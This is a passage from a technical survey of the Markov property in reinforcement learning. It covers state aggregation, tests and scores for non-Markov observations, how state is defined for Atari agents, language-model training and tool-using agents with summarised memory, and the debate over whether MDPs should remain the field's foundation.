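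They propose ranking policies by average reward per step instead. This gives the same ranking as discounting if each observation's value is weighted by how often the agent sees it, because the weighted sum is the average reward divided by 1 − γ. For the machine that always runs, the Monte Carlo values give 0.875 × 30.6 − 0.125 × 13.9 = 25, which is the average reward of 2.5 divided by 1 − 0.9.

Monte Carlo estimates of a policy's average reward do not use the Markov property, so with enough data an agent can find the best of any finite list of policies. The difficulty is that the list can be very long. *Learning Policies with External Memory* offers some evidence for methods between Monte Carlo estimation and one-step learning. It reports that basic Q-learning, a one-step method, often does poorly when observations hide part of the state, while Sarsa(λ), a relative of TD(λ) that learns from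 the actions the agent actually takes, often does very well with memoryless policies.

*Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* (2023) proves that Q-learning converges in a wide range of non-Markov environments, under conditions on the long-run behaviour of the data. But the limit can still give a poor policy, as the machine example shows. The paper also describes an earlier, more useful result, that the limit of Q-learning on a finite window of recent measurements is close to optimal if the effect of the initial belief about the hidden state fades quickly enough.

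### When merging histories does no harm

Q-learning does not need a Markov state. Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, considers an agent that sorts its histories into a finite number of groups and treats each group as a state. Suppose that within each group, each action's optimal value is the same after every history. We can then build an MDP whose states are the groups by averaging the probabilities within each group, using any weights. Solving this MDP gives the correct values and an optimal policy, even if the groups are far from Markov.

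Hutter's example has four states and no choices. The figures below are for γ = 0.9.

| State | Reward | Next state | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0.24 | X₂ or Y₁, equally likely | 4.74 |
| X₂ | 0 | Y₁ | 4.74 |
| Y₁ | 0.76 | X₁ or Y₂, equally likely | 5.26 |
| Y₂ | 1 | X₁ | 5.26 |

Suppose we merge X₁ and X₂ into one state X, and Y₁ and Y₂ into one state Y. X is not Markov, because the probability that X follows X is 0.5 from X₁ and 0 from X₂. But the states in each pair have the same value. A step to Y is worth 0.53 more than a step to X, and X₁ leads to Y only half the time, so X₁ loses 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.53 = 0.24 compared with X₂. The reward in X₁ is higher by exactly that amount.

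Majeed and Hutter prove that Q-learning also finds the correct values under this condition, if rewards are bounded, the learning rates shrink at a suitable speed and the agent can always get back to every group. Their proof extends the contraction argument for the Bellman equation. Different histories in a group produce different average Q-learning updates, but each average update shrinks the largest error by the factor γ and moves the estimates towards the same target, the optimal values. The result therefore doesn't depend on the order of the histories or on the policy that gathers the data, as long as the policy keeps trying every action.

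Majeed and Hutter test this on Hutter's example and on another in which the chance that the environment accepts an input depends on the share of inputs it has accepted so far. No finite number of hidden states can describe that second process, yet Q-learning found the correct values for its three groups. The example works because they chose rewards that exactly cancel the effect of the history, which would rarely happen in a real task.

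They also call the condition necessary for Q-learning to converge. It is necessary for convergence to the optimal values of every action, because a table with one entry per group can't store two different values for the same action. But an agent can learn the best policy without it. Suppose the operator counts runs since the last service and writes "two or more" from the second run on. The value of running again falls from 48.2 after two runs to about 45.7 after very many, so the condition fails. Servicing is still the best action at all of these counts, because it is always worth 49.6. Q-learning on these notes therefore leads to the best schedule (run, run, service), whatever mixture of counts the data contain.

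Another of Hutter's theorems shows that if all histories in a group have the same best action and the same optimal value, the averaged MDP's optimal policy is also optimal in the original process, even if the values of the other actions differ.

Merging states that agree only on the best action can make a worse action look better. Hutter proves this with two states and two actions. In the poor state, action α pays 1/6 and β pays 0. In the rich state, α pays 1 and β pays 1/2. After α the process is always in the poor state, and after β it is in either state with equal probability. An agent that cares only about the next reward should choose α in both states. But if the two states are merged and each action's record comes from an agent that always takes that action, the record for α comes entirely from the poor state and averages 1/6, while the record for β averages 1/4, so β looks better.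 The same reversal happens for any γ below 2/5, and other examples produce it for every γ below 1.

The theorems allow small errors. If the optimal values within a group differ by at most ε, the policy from the averaged MDP loses at most 2ε / (1 − γ)². At γ = 0.9 this bound is 200ε, which can be too large to be useful. For the notepad, ε is about 2.5, so the bound is 500, although the actual loss is 0 and the machine can never return more than 100.

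The bound limits how many states are needed. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.9, there are two actions, and a loss of up to 1 is acceptable. Then ε can be 1/200. Optimal values lie between 0 and 10, so 2,000 intervals of width ε cover them. Grouping histories by the intervals that contain their two optimal values, one for each action, gives at most 2,000² = 4 million groups. This limit holds however complicated the environment is, but grouping the histories requires the optimal values, which the agent is trying to learn.

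### Testing whether the past still helps

A designer who cannot compute optimal values can still test whether the chosen state is Markov. Shi and colleagues developed a statistical test for this, the first they know of for sequential decisions.

The test uses the present to make two predictions, one of a later state and one of the previous state and action. It then multiplies the two prediction errors and averages the products over the data. If the present contains everything that links past and future, the errors are unrelated and the average should be close to 0.

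In the machine example, suppose the operator always runs the machine and treats "working" or "stopped" as the state. Of the steps on which the machine is working, one in seven comes just after a repair and one in seven ends in a stoppage, so the predicted probability of each is 1/7. The two events never coincide, because a machine that has just been repaired is good and cannot stop on its next run. The average product of the two prediction errors is therefore 0 − 1/7 × 1/7, or about −0.02. In a log of 36 working steps, chance alone typically produces a deviation from zero of this size. In a log of 900, the deviation is about five times what chance typically produces.

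Because real states contain several continuous measurements, Shi and colleagues predict sines and cosines of random combinations of the measurements, which lets the test detect relationships that a correlation would miss. They fit random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, on some of the records and calculate the prediction errors on others. If the state is Markov, the average product of the forward and backward errors is 0 as long as either prediction is correct, so moderate inaccuracy in both does little harm. The test compares the largest deviation from 0, over many combinations and several time gaps, with a threshold from simulation.

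One way to choose how much history a state needs is to start with one step of records and add steps until a test no longer rejects the Markov property. If the test still rejects the property at some maximum length, the process is treated as a partially observable MDP (POMDP).

Shi and colleagues applied this test to records from six people with type 1 diabetes over eight weeks. The state for each hour contains the average blood glucose, an estimate of carbohydrates eaten and the intensity of exercise. The action is the insulin dose, and the reward depends on the next hour's glucose. They rejected the Markov property if the p-value, the probability that a Markov process would produce a deviation at least as large as the one in the data, was below 0.01. They also learned a policy from each length of record on three of the patients and estimated its value on the other three, repeating this for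 all 20 ways of dividing the group.

| Hours of records in the state | p-value | Estimated value of the learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −90.8 |
| 2 | 0 | −57.5 |
| 3 | 0.001 | −63.8 |
| 4 | 0.068 | −52.6 |

The procedure stopped at four hours and so selected a fourth-order model, which also had the best estimated value of the ten lengths tested. The evidence that one hour of history is too little is strong, but the evidence for four in particular is much weaker. Eight hours scored −54.9, three hours did worse than two, and with six patients such differences could easily be noise. The method that estimated the values also bootstraps, so it is reliable only if its state is Markov.

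A p-value of 0.068 means only that the data did not contradict, at the chosen threshold, the hypothesis that four hours are enough. The machine has no finite order, but an operator testing longer and longer windows would need an enormous log to discover this. The chance of a stoppage is 0.181 after four uneventful runs and nearly 0.2 after very many. Detecting that difference with 80% probability and a 5% risk of a false alarm takes about 6,000 runs of each kind. With less data, the operator would probably stop at a short window and conclude that the process is Markov.

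Shi and colleagues' simulations give an idea of the risk of error. In a simulated version of the diabetes problem with a true order of four, the test wrongly rejected Markov states at about the intended rate, and it rejected shorter windows more often as the number of patients grew. They also simulated the tiger problem, in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors, each attempt to listen indicates the right door 70% of the time, and no finite window is Markov. With a threshold of 0.1, the test rejected windows in well over half of the simulations for almost every length and amount of data. But the procedure recognises a POMDP only if it rejects all ten lengths, so at these rates it could still often reach the wrong conclusion.

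Test results also depend on the policy that gathered the data. If an operator always services the machine, no test on the log would detect a violation. Shi and colleagues also assume that the actions in the data depended only on the recorded state. People with diabetes choose their insulin doses knowing how they feel and what they plan to eat, so their records may be confounded, like the log of the mechanic who saw the wear.

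### Scoring the size of a violation

A test answers yes or no. Mysore (2026), in *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, proposes a score between 0 and 1 instead. A random forest predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. A linear regression then tries to predict the forest's errors, once from the current observation and action alone and once with the two previous steps added. The score is

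(E₁ − E₂) / E₁,

where E₁ is the regression's squared error without the history and E₂ is its squared error with it, both on data that the regression has not seen. If the history makes the predictions worse, the score is 0. The forest comes first so that complicated but Markov dynamics do not look like a violation.

Mysore tested the score on six simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) and making a two-legged robot walk. Each task was paired with up to three learning algorithms, for a total of 16 settings. After training, Mysore added noise to the recorded observations. The noise at each step was some fraction of the previous step's noise, from 0 to 0.9, plus a new random amount. A larger fraction makes successive observations more strongly correlated, so the score should rise with it.

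The score rose in 7 of the 16 settings, fell in 8 and showed no clear trend in one. Mysore attributes the falling scores to the forest. In tasks with few measurements and very regular movements, the forest can fit both the dynamics and the noise. Its remaining errors then contain little for the history to explain, and the effect grows as the noise becomes more predictable. This explanation fits some results better than others. CartPole has only four measurements, yet its score rose with both algorithms. The score for a hopping robot with eleven measurements fell with two algorithms and rose with the third.

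Mysore also trained agents with the noise present throughout. In 13 of the 16 settings they did significantly worse than without it, and one running robot's reward dropped from 8,920 to −42. These results don't isolate the effect of losing the Markov property, because noise that keeps nine-tenths of its previous value at each step has about 5.3 times the variance of noise that keeps none. Mysore acknowledges that the experiment doesn't separate the noise's strength from its correlation, and that the score has no known error rates.

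*Quantifying First-Order Markov Violations in Noisy Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, 2025) uses an earlier version of the score, which adds up the linear correlations between measurements two or more steps apart that remain after accounting for other recent measurements. This score does not always match the loss in reward. In CartPole, strong independent noise cut the reward sharply while the score stayed near 0. The score failed to detect a real violation, because independent noise does break the Markov property of the observations. If a sensor gives a puck's position with a random error, for example, earlier readings help to estimate its true position. The score can also overstate the harm. In a task that involves swinging up a two-part pendulum, agents performed almost perfectly despite a moderate score.

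The most practical of Mysore's experiments hides both velocities in CartPole, so the agent sees only the cart's position and the pole's angle. Each figure in the table is the average reward over five training runs, out of a maximum of 500.

| Observations | Policy using the current observation | Policy using the last three observations |
|---|---|---|
| all four measurements | 500 | 500 |
| velocities hidden | 43.1 | 500 |

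On data from a trained policy, the score was 0 with all measurements and 0.42 with the velocities hidden, so a designer could have used it to decide when to add the history. But the three-observation policy also reached 500 when the history was unnecessary, so a designer who always included a short history would have done just as well here without the score.

On data from an untrained policy that acted at random, the score with hidden velocities was 0.002, although the violation was the same as with the trained policy because the observations lacked the velocities in both cases. Mysore suggests that a trained policy keeps the pole in a narrow range of positions where the missing velocities matter more. A random policy is ideal for checking the Markov property when the probabilities are known exactly, because it reaches every history, but it can be the worst choice when the log is limited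 and the score is imperfect. Mysore also found scores near 0 for random policies when the recordings contained correlated noise, and counts this as a sign that the score does not raise false alarms. But that noise makes the observations non-Markov whatever the policy, so the score missed violations in these cases.

### Comparing two estimates of the same value

Disagreement between TD and Monte Carlo can reveal that the property fails. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) measures the gap between the values TD(λ) gives for two settings of λ, such as 0 and 1. The gap is 0 in every MDP. For the machine that always runs, it is about 1 for "working" and 7.6 for "stopped", and an operator can calculate it without knowing that wear exists.

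One of their examples is a corridor that ends in a junction. The colour of the first square, blue or red, determines whether the agent should turn up or down at the junction, but the agent cannot see the colour after leaving that square. Suppose the two colours are equally likely and a memoryless agent turns up with probability 2/3. The correct turn gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0, without discounting. If blue means up, the Monte Carlo value is 2/3 for a blue start and 1/3 for a red one. The junction looks the same for both colours, so TD learns a single value for it, the average of 1/2. TD then uses that value to estimate the value of both starts, so it gives 1/2 for each.

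If the agent went up exactly half the time, all these values would be 1/2 and the gap would vanish. Allen and colleagues prove that such coincidences are rare. If any memoryless policy produces a gap in an environment, a policy with randomly chosen action probabilities produces one with probability 1. A designer who suspects a coincidence can change the policy slightly and measure again.

This detector measures something different from the tests based on prediction. If the operator's observation includes the film on the workshop television, a good enough prediction test would reject the Markov property, because earlier scenes help to predict the next one. But the film creates no gap, because it does not affect the income. Hutter's four merged states also create no gap, since the values there are correct and a learner loses nothing.

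The gap can be 0 even when the Markov property fails. In a problem that Allen and colleagues call Parity Check, the agent sees red or blue, then pink or cyan, and must then go up if the colours belong together (red with pink, blue with cyan) and down if they don't. Each colour alone has an expected return of 0 under every memoryless policy, so TD and Monte Carlo agree, although an agent with memory could do much better. Giving the agent one bit of memory, with random rules for setting it, almost always makes a gap appear. In an MDP, the gap would stay at 0 with the added memory.

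Penalising the gap during training can also help an agent learn what to remember. Allen and colleagues trained a neural network with memory to produce both estimates and penalised the difference between them. On each of four hard tasks, including Battleship and a version of Pac-Man with short-range sensors, it earned significantly more reward than the same kind of network trained without the penalty. Two of the tasks were a smaller and a larger version of a problem in which a rover uses an unreliable sensor to search for valuable rocks. In the larger version, the networks without the penalty quickly learned to leave at once for a reward of 10 and never improved on it.

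The theorems apply only to estimates that have converged. During training, TD and Monte Carlo estimates can also differ because one has learned faster, so a gap at that stage does not prove that the Markov property fails.

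## What reinforcement learning systems use as state, and the dispute over the formalism

Designers of large learning systems seldom test whether their state is Markov. They usually choose a state by convention and keep it if the agent earns enough reward. These conventions have changed as neural networks have improved, and the choice of state is an open question again for agents built on language models.

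### From stacked frames to recurrent networks

DQN, the neural-network version of Q-learning, became famous for learning Atari games from the screen alone. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, and a single frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. This is the same problem as with the sliding puck, and DeepMind's researchers solved it the same way, by using the last four frames as the state.

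An online course from Daily Dose of Data Science calls the single frame non-Markov and the four frames approximately Markov. The four frames are only approximately Markov because the ball in the original arcade game speeds up after the fourth and twelfth hits, and the frames show the ball's speed but not how many hits there have been.

Each frame had 84 × 84 pixels in 256 shades of grey, so there are about 10⁶⁷⁹⁷⁰ possible stacks of four frames. No table could hold a value for each one, so the network has to give similar stacks similar values. Most of the practical benefit comes from this generalisation.

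Lecture slides from McGill University (2026) state that anything the agent should have remembered, such as earlier frames or words, counts as part of the state. A window of four frames cannot meet this requirement if the important event happened a minute ago, but a recurrent network can in principle. It keeps a list of numbers and computes a new list at each step from the old one and the latest observation. A belief state or a count of runs is updated the same way. In 2015 Matthew Hausknecht and Peter Stone added a recurrent layer to DQN and gave the network one frame at a time. It played about as well as the four-frame version, and it could also play when the screen went blank at random half the time. Such a list is not guaranteed to be a Markov state, because training adjusts it only to improve the value estimates.

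Transformers, the networks behind current language models, can read thousands of past items at once, so a designer can often give the network the whole history instead of a summary.

### The text so far as the state

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, they usually describe the task as the following MDP:

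- The state is the prompt followed by every token the model has written so far.
- An action is the choice of the next token.
- The next state is the old state with the new token added at the end.
- The reward is 0 until the model ends its answer. A grader, which may be a program, a person or another model, then gives the answer a score.

This process is Markov by construction, because the current state and the action determine the next state exactly and the score depends only on the finished text. The state also includes the length of the answer, which shows how many steps have passed, so a limit on length does not break the Markov property the way a hidden time limit does in other tasks.

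The Markov property holds so easily because the state is the complete history. For the same reason, the theorem that an agent can ignore its history does not simplify the decision here. Each state is one token longer than the last, so no state occurs twice in an episode. Different episodes share a state only if they begin with the same text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible answers of 1,000 tokens.

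Suppose a model is prompted to add twenty numbers and writes out a running total. It can reach the total of the first ten in thousands of wordings. If that total is correct, these texts are about equally good places to continue from, but they are unrelated states in the MDP. What the model learns from one wording helps with another only because the network generalises.

Many training methods for language models barely use the Markov property. They compare an answer's final score with the scores of other answers to the same prompt, and use the difference to make all the tokens in the answer more or less likely. This is a Monte Carlo method, so it does not use one state's estimated value to update another's.

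### Models that reason before they answer

Many language models write a long passage of reasoning before their final answer. In the token-level MDP, the reasoning tokens are ordinary actions that receive no reward themselves. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) investigate why training by reward would favour these tokens.

One extension of the MDP adds thought states and thought actions. The agent's state becomes a pair (s, τ), where s is the environment state and τ is the thought state. An ordinary action works as in a standard MDP and leaves τ unchanged. A thought action changes τ, leaves s unchanged and earns no reward. For a mathematics problem, s would be the question and τ the reasoning so far.

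Hanna and Corrado prove that an optimal policy never takes a thought action, assuming that rewards are never negative and a positive one is always reachable. Suppose an optimal policy had k thoughts before acting, and the last one led to thought state τ*. Its return would be γᵏ v(s, τ*). But the agent could act at once and behave from then on as if it had already had those thoughts. Its return would then be v(s, τ*), which is larger because γ is below 1. Without the assumptions about rewards, an agent might think just to put off a loss.

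Thinking can still appear during learning. In Hanna and Corrado's example, an agent with two thought states walks along a row of ten squares with a reward at the right-hand end, and γ = 0.9. At first the policy walks away from the reward in thought state 0 and towards it in thought state 1. After one round of policy improvement, an agent in thought state 0 first switches to thought state 1 and then walks to the reward. After four rounds, it walks directly when it is close to the reward and still thinks first when it is far away. After ten rounds, it never thinks. With a reward of 1, walking directly from the far end returns 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, and thinking first returns 0.9⁹, or about 0.39.

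Policy improvement therefore selects a thought only if the current policy does better from the new thought state than from the old one. Whether thinking emerges depends on what the policy can already do when training starts. Hanna and Corrado report that open-source language models meet this condition.

An ideal agent would immediately answer every question correctly, but a network with a fixed amount of computation per token may be unable to do this for a hard problem. Reasoning lets it use more computation on the same state. The MDP model also assumes that the environment waits while the agent thinks. This assumption suits written answers and board games, but Hanna and Corrado point out that it does not suit driving.

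### Agents that use tools

An agent that searches the web, edits files or talks to a customer has a hidden environment, unlike an agent that only writes text, whose whole environment is the text itself. *AgentOCR* (2026) gives the usual formulation, in which the model chooses its next action based on the task instruction and the full record of past observations and actions. Engineers often call this record the transcript or the context.

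The transcript is distinct from the condition of the outside world. If an agent reads a file and a colleague then changes it, the transcript still shows the old version. In the machine example, the transcript corresponds to the logbook and the file to the hidden wear. The transcript is nevertheless a Markov state because it is the complete history. The agent has no other evidence, so the transcript gives the best forecast the agent can make of what it will find when it opens the file again.

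The latest observation alone is usually not a Markov state. *AMBER* (2026), a paper on agents that use websites, explains that the current page does not show which parts of the task are finished or which attempts have failed.

Deleting the agent's earlier reasoning from the transcript doesn't break the Markov property if the outside world responds only to what the agent does, because the forecasts stay the same. The agent may have to redo that reasoning, which takes time but doesn't affect the property.

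The full transcript becomes impractical in long tasks. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the transcript has 200,000 tokens after 100 steps, and a model that rereads the whole transcript at every step has processed about 10 million tokens by then. Every model also has a context window, which limits how much text it can read at once.

A longer context can also make the model's decisions worse. *InfiAgent* (2026) cites evidence that performance often falls as the context fills up. An ideal planner would not have this problem, because it could ignore information it did not need. The paper proposes storing the task's lasting state in files and keeping only a limited amount of text in the context.

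### Summaries that replace the transcript

Other designs keep a summary written by the model and discard the rest. *IterResearch* (Chen, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent of this kind for research questions that need many web searches. Its state, called the workspace, consists of the question, a report written by the model, and the latest action with the tool's response. In each round, the model reads the workspace, thinks, rewrites the report and chooses the next action. The system then builds the next workspace from only the question, the new report, the action and the tool's response. The workspace stays about the same size however long the search lasts.

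Training gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. A decision made k rounds before the end of a successful search receives γᵏ, so shorter searches are rewarded more. If γ were 0.95, the first decision would receive about 0.77 in a search that succeeded five rounds later and about 0.36 in one that took twenty.

Chen and colleagues found that the agent's score rose from 3.5% to 42.5% as they raised the limit on interactions from 2 to 2,048, with a context of only 40,000 tokens. Across six benchmarks, the agent beat other open-source agents by an average of 14.5 percentage points. The rise in score shows the value of a longer search, but not how much the report leaves out. In a more direct comparison, frontier models without extra training scored 12.7 to 19.2 points higher on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, with the report than with ReAct, a method that adds everything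 to one growing transcript. The report contains less information than the transcript, so the gain must come from the models' difficulty in using long texts.

#### Whether the report is a Markov state

Chen and colleagues claim that the workspace contains everything relevant to the decision, so the full history is unnecessary. *WebResearcher* (2025), which presents an earlier version of the method, goes further and claims that the compact state "ensures the Markov property", but the design does not ensure it.

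Suppose a document is equally likely to be in archive A or archive B. The agent searched one of them, found nothing, and has since done something else. Its workspace contains only the report "not found yet". Searching A will certainly fail if the agent already searched A, and certainly succeed if it searched B. The workspace is the same in both cases but the chance of success differs, so the workspace is not Markov. Naming the searched archive in the report would solve the problem.

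This doesn't show up in the formalism because the formalism assumes that a tool's response depends only on the action. Under that assumption, two identical searches of the same archive would be independent, and the second might succeed where the first had failed. On the real web, a search that finds nothing is evidence about whether the next one will succeed.

The report's quality therefore depends on the model that writes it. Writing the report is part of the action, so the design amounts to a POMDP policy that chooses what to keep in its memory. Training can improve that choice, but the format does not guarantee the Markov property.

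#### Other kinds of summary

*ClueFlow* (2026) compares several ways of keeping such a state. Re-TRAC compresses each complete attempt at a question into a structured summary that guides the next attempt. Table-as-Search keeps a table of candidate answers and the conditions they must meet, and searches by adding rows and filling cells. ClueFlow itself checks each change to the state and traces it back to the browser action that supports it, so that training can credit the actions that produced useful findings.

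In *MEM1* (2025), the model merges its reasoning and memory into a single internal state. The model achieved competitive results on question answering and web navigation with much less memory. The method needs rewards that a program can verify, which many open-ended tasks do not have.

AMBER's agent can add notes to its memory but cannot rewrite old ones, so a careless update cannot erase an earlier finding. However, the memory grows with the length of the task.

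Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, do not let the acting model write the summary at all. An ordinary computer program updates it:

sₜ = φ(sₜ₋₁, oₜ, aₜ₋₁),

where φ is the program, oₜ is the new observation and aₜ₋₁ is the last action. The program might pick out facts from an observation, update a counter and discard the text. A language model proposes changes to the program and combines parts of different versions. The search keeps versions that use little text, as long as the agent's success rate stays close to its rate with the full transcript.

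Chittepu and colleagues tested the method on ten families of tasks in two text-based simulators, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. The programs cut the average amount of text the model read by up to 71% in ALFWorld and up to 57% in ScienceWorld. The success rate was 1.7 percentage points higher than with the full transcript, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.8 points lower to 5.3 points higher.

| Design | What the agent carries forward | How it changes |
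|---|---|---|
| full transcript | everything | grows at every step |
| Chen and colleagues | question, report, last action and response | the model rewrites the report every round |
| Re-TRAC | a structured summary | updated after each complete attempt |
| Table-as-Search | a table of candidates and conditions | the agent adds rows and fills cells |
| *AMBER* | notes | the agent adds notes and never rewrites them |
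| Chittepu and colleagues | the variables of a program | the program updates them at every step |

These designs also differ in what they require of a summary. An information state must predict the next reward and its own next value. AMBER requires an agent with the summary to behave approximately as it would with the full history. Chittepu and colleagues require only that the agent succeed about as often. They prove that its success rate falls by at most the sum, over all steps, of the differences between its action probabilities with the summary and with the full history. If these differ by 0.01 at each of 30 steps, success falls by at most 30 percentage points. Many different courses of action can complete the same task, so the bound is loose, and requiring the same behaviour would rule out useful summaries.

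Their weaker requirement has a drawback, because it applies to one particular agent. If that agent never uses some piece of evidence, the search can drop it without lowering the success rate, even though a better agent might have needed it.

### The objection that learning should never end

Researchers describe all these designs in the language of MDPs. Some think the MDP is a poor foundation for reinforcement learning, mainly because it encourages people to look for a fixed solution.

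Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, object to habits of thought that the MDP supports. The field has a standard mathematical model of an environment but not of an agent. Q-learning is only an example of an agent, as a particular maze is only an example of an environment. Every finite discounted MDP has an optimal stationary policy, so researchers tend to treat learning as a search that ends once that policy is found. Abel and colleagues would rather treat learning as adaptation, in which an agent keeps improving. They also question whether rewards can express every goal, because of the limits on Markov rewards described earlier.

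They still regard MDPs as an important special case and object to the field's emphasis on them, not to the mathematics. They leave open the hardest part of their proposal, which is how to judge an agent that has no solution to reach.

#### A world larger than the agent

The "big world hypothesis", published in 2024 by Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook, is that in many problems the world is far more complex than the agent. According to a 2023 summary of an earlier talk by Javed from Amii, a Canadian AI institute, such an agent cannot represent the optimal policy even with infinite data. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton argues that the hypothesis must be true because the world contains many other agents. An agent therefore has to use approximations, and the best approximation depends on which part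 of the world it is in. When it moves to another part, it has to learn again, so learning might never end.

Suppose a factory has a million machines, and the operator with a gauge looks after one for several hundred steps before moving to the next. Half the machines are fragile and, when worn, stop on one run in two. The other half are sturdy and, when worn, stop on one run in fifty. The table gives the expected return of three rules for a machine that starts good.

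| Operator's rule | Fragile machine | Sturdy machine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| always service when worn | 84.7 | 84.7 | 84.7 |
| always run | 40.1 | 93.5 | 66.8 |
| use the better rule for each machine | 84.7 | 93.5 | 89.1 |

An operator with a list of every machine's kind could follow the last rule forever without learning anything more. An operator who can remember only one machine has to find out its kind each time, at some cost the table leaves out. In both cases the factory is an ordinary MDP with an optimal stationary policy, but only the first operator can store that policy.

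The argument depends on the agent's limits, so it might not apply to a larger agent. *The World Is Bigger!* tries to avoid this problem by making the agent part of the environment it is learning about, which constrains the agent whatever its capacity. The paper proposes this instead of limits imposed by a researcher, which it describes as often ad hoc.

#### Starting from histories

Bowling and Elelimy (2025) propose the most complete alternative in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*. They identify four foundations of the field and argue that each makes the others harder to give up.

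| Traditional foundation | Proposed replacement |
|---|---|
| Markov decision process | history process |
| optimal policies and other fixed results of training | behaviour in response to experience |
| expected sum of rewards | hindsight rationality |
| tasks in episodes | tasks with no clear Markov state and no resets |

They object mainly to the assumptions that usually come with MDPs, especially that the agent can return to earlier states. A person can never return to the state they were in before reading a sentence. Replacing the MDP with a POMDP would not help, because researchers usually make the same assumptions about its hidden states.

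A history process is a function that gives the probability of each next observation after any history and action. The definition does not require Markov states or repetition. The agent sorts histories into a finite set of groups, which Bowling and Elelimy call states, and a policy chooses actions from the current group. A learning rule selects a policy after each history, so the agent can keep changing its policy forever. *Position* (2026), which argues that systems should keep learning after deployment, also defines the environment by histories and does not assume that the agent can revisit one.

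Without resets, nobody can estimate the expected return from the start by trying many times. Bowling and Elelimy instead judge an agent in the situations it actually reaches. Take some change to its policy, called a deviation, such as "always use policy π". At each step t, compare the expected return from then on with and without the deviation. The average difference is the agent's regret:

(1/T) Σₜ [ return from step t with the deviation − return from step t without it ].

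An agent is rational in hindsight for a given set of deviations if its regret for each deviation goes to zero or below as T grows. This definition constrains the agent's behaviour without referring to an optimal policy.

Bowling and Elelimy argue that, without further assumptions about the environment, this standard requires an agent to keep learning. This is right for an agent that must meet the standard in every environment, since a fixed rule would fail if nearly all the machines turned out to be sturdy, or if they became fragile later. But in some environments an agent can meet the standard without learning. In the factory with equal numbers of both kinds of machine, no other fixed rule based on the gauge earns more on average than servicing every worn machine. An operator who always does so has no regret compared with those rules, although an operator who adapted could earn up to 89.1.

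An agent can also meet the standard after making an irreversible mistake. Suppose the operator sells the machine on the first day. No policy can earn anything after that, so the regret at every later step is zero. The first day's contribution to the average regret then shrinks toward zero, even if that day's regret is large. In response to a more general version of this objection, Bowling and Elelimy argue that regret measures what the agent would have preferred in the situations it actually faced. They concede that it cannot rank agents by quality, because different agents face different situations.

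They also claim that an agent can estimate its regret from its own experience if it chooses actions randomly enough. The method gives extra weight to stretches of experience that match what the deviation would have done. The estimate is correct on average but can be extremely noisy. With γ = 0.9, discounting reduces a reward's weight to below 1% after 44 steps. If an agent tosses a coin between two actions, its choices match a given deterministic policy for all 44 steps about once in 18 trillion (2⁴⁴) attempts.

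### Whether the defences meet the objection

A textbook defence of the formalism is that the Markov property restricts the state and not the world, so a designer who finds that it fails should add more information to the state. This answers the complaint that the world is not Markov, but it doesn't help the designer find a state small enough to use.

The two sides use the word "state" differently. Szepesvári says that calling non-Markov observations states is a frequent mistake in the literature, and thinks it devalues the concept. Bowling and Elelimy deliberately use the word this way, and note that their states place no restriction on the environment. They hold that the state belongs to the agent, so an agent can have a bad state, which would be a contradiction in Szepesvári's usage.

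#### An MDP whose states are histories

A stronger defence is that every history process is already an MDP, with histories as its states. *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2026) instead treats the history-based model as the general one, and the MDP as the special case in which a state summarises the history without losing anything that matters for the decision. Both descriptions are correct, because the first allows the state to be the whole history.

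The mathematics supports this defence more than the critics suggest. Bowling and Elelimy assume finitely many actions and observations, a bounded reward and discounting. Under these assumptions, the contraction argument for the Bellman equation works even though there are infinitely many histories, so there is always a fixed optimal rule for choosing actions from histories. Bowling and Elelimy write that environments suited to continual learning should not allow a fixed optimal policy, but if such a rule counts as a policy, every environment that meets their assumptions allows one.

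A fixed rule for choosing actions can describe an agent that learns forever. For example, the best plan for a slot machine with unknown odds is a fixed rule that responds to every success and failure. Whether an agent "stops learning" therefore depends on whether its memory counts as part of the state or the policy.

In the Sequoia interview, Sutton criticises language models because their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, never change while people use them. When the interviewer mentions that the models remember things about a user and learn from the conversation, Sutton repeats this point. But if the transcript is the state, a model with fixed weights can adapt to anything in the transcript. The remaining disagreement is a practical one about how much an agent can learn from a limited amount of text, and the summaries described above are attempts to help it learn more.

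The defence that the full history can serve as the state fails for learning. An agent meets each full history at most once, so Q-learning's guarantee does not apply, and the agent can never check any entry in the optimal rule twice. The defence therefore does not solve the critics' problem of how to compress the history. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accepts that the agent must do this, and looks for small sets of states that allow nearly optimal decisions.

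#### Starting with the simple case

Szepesvári defends the formalism more modestly. He grants that the Markov property is a special case that we cannot expect to hold in general, but thinks it sensible to start small and hope that the results carry over with some extra work. Many have, including Bellman's equation, which works for beliefs and information states, and Q-learning, which finds the right values for some groupings of histories that are far from Markov. Results that assume an agent returns to earlier states, or can store the best policy, have carried over less well. Bowling, Elelimy, Javed and Sutton object to these assumptions.

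An early edition of Sutton and Barto's textbook, quoted in *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* (2026), also suggests that lacking a perfect Markov state is "probably not a severe problem". Its example is poker, which people play well even though their mental pictures of the game are surely not Markov. But the 2026 paper calls the assumptions behind MDPs restrictive and implausible in many applications. It suggests that a learning system should also use the choices of people who have information that the data lack, like the mechanic who can see the wear.

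The machine without a gauge shows that both views can be right. An operator who kept a short, non-Markov count of runs lost no return, while one who kept no record lost at least a fifth of it. How much a non-Markov state reduces the return depends on what the state leaves out.

### Game theory starts from histories

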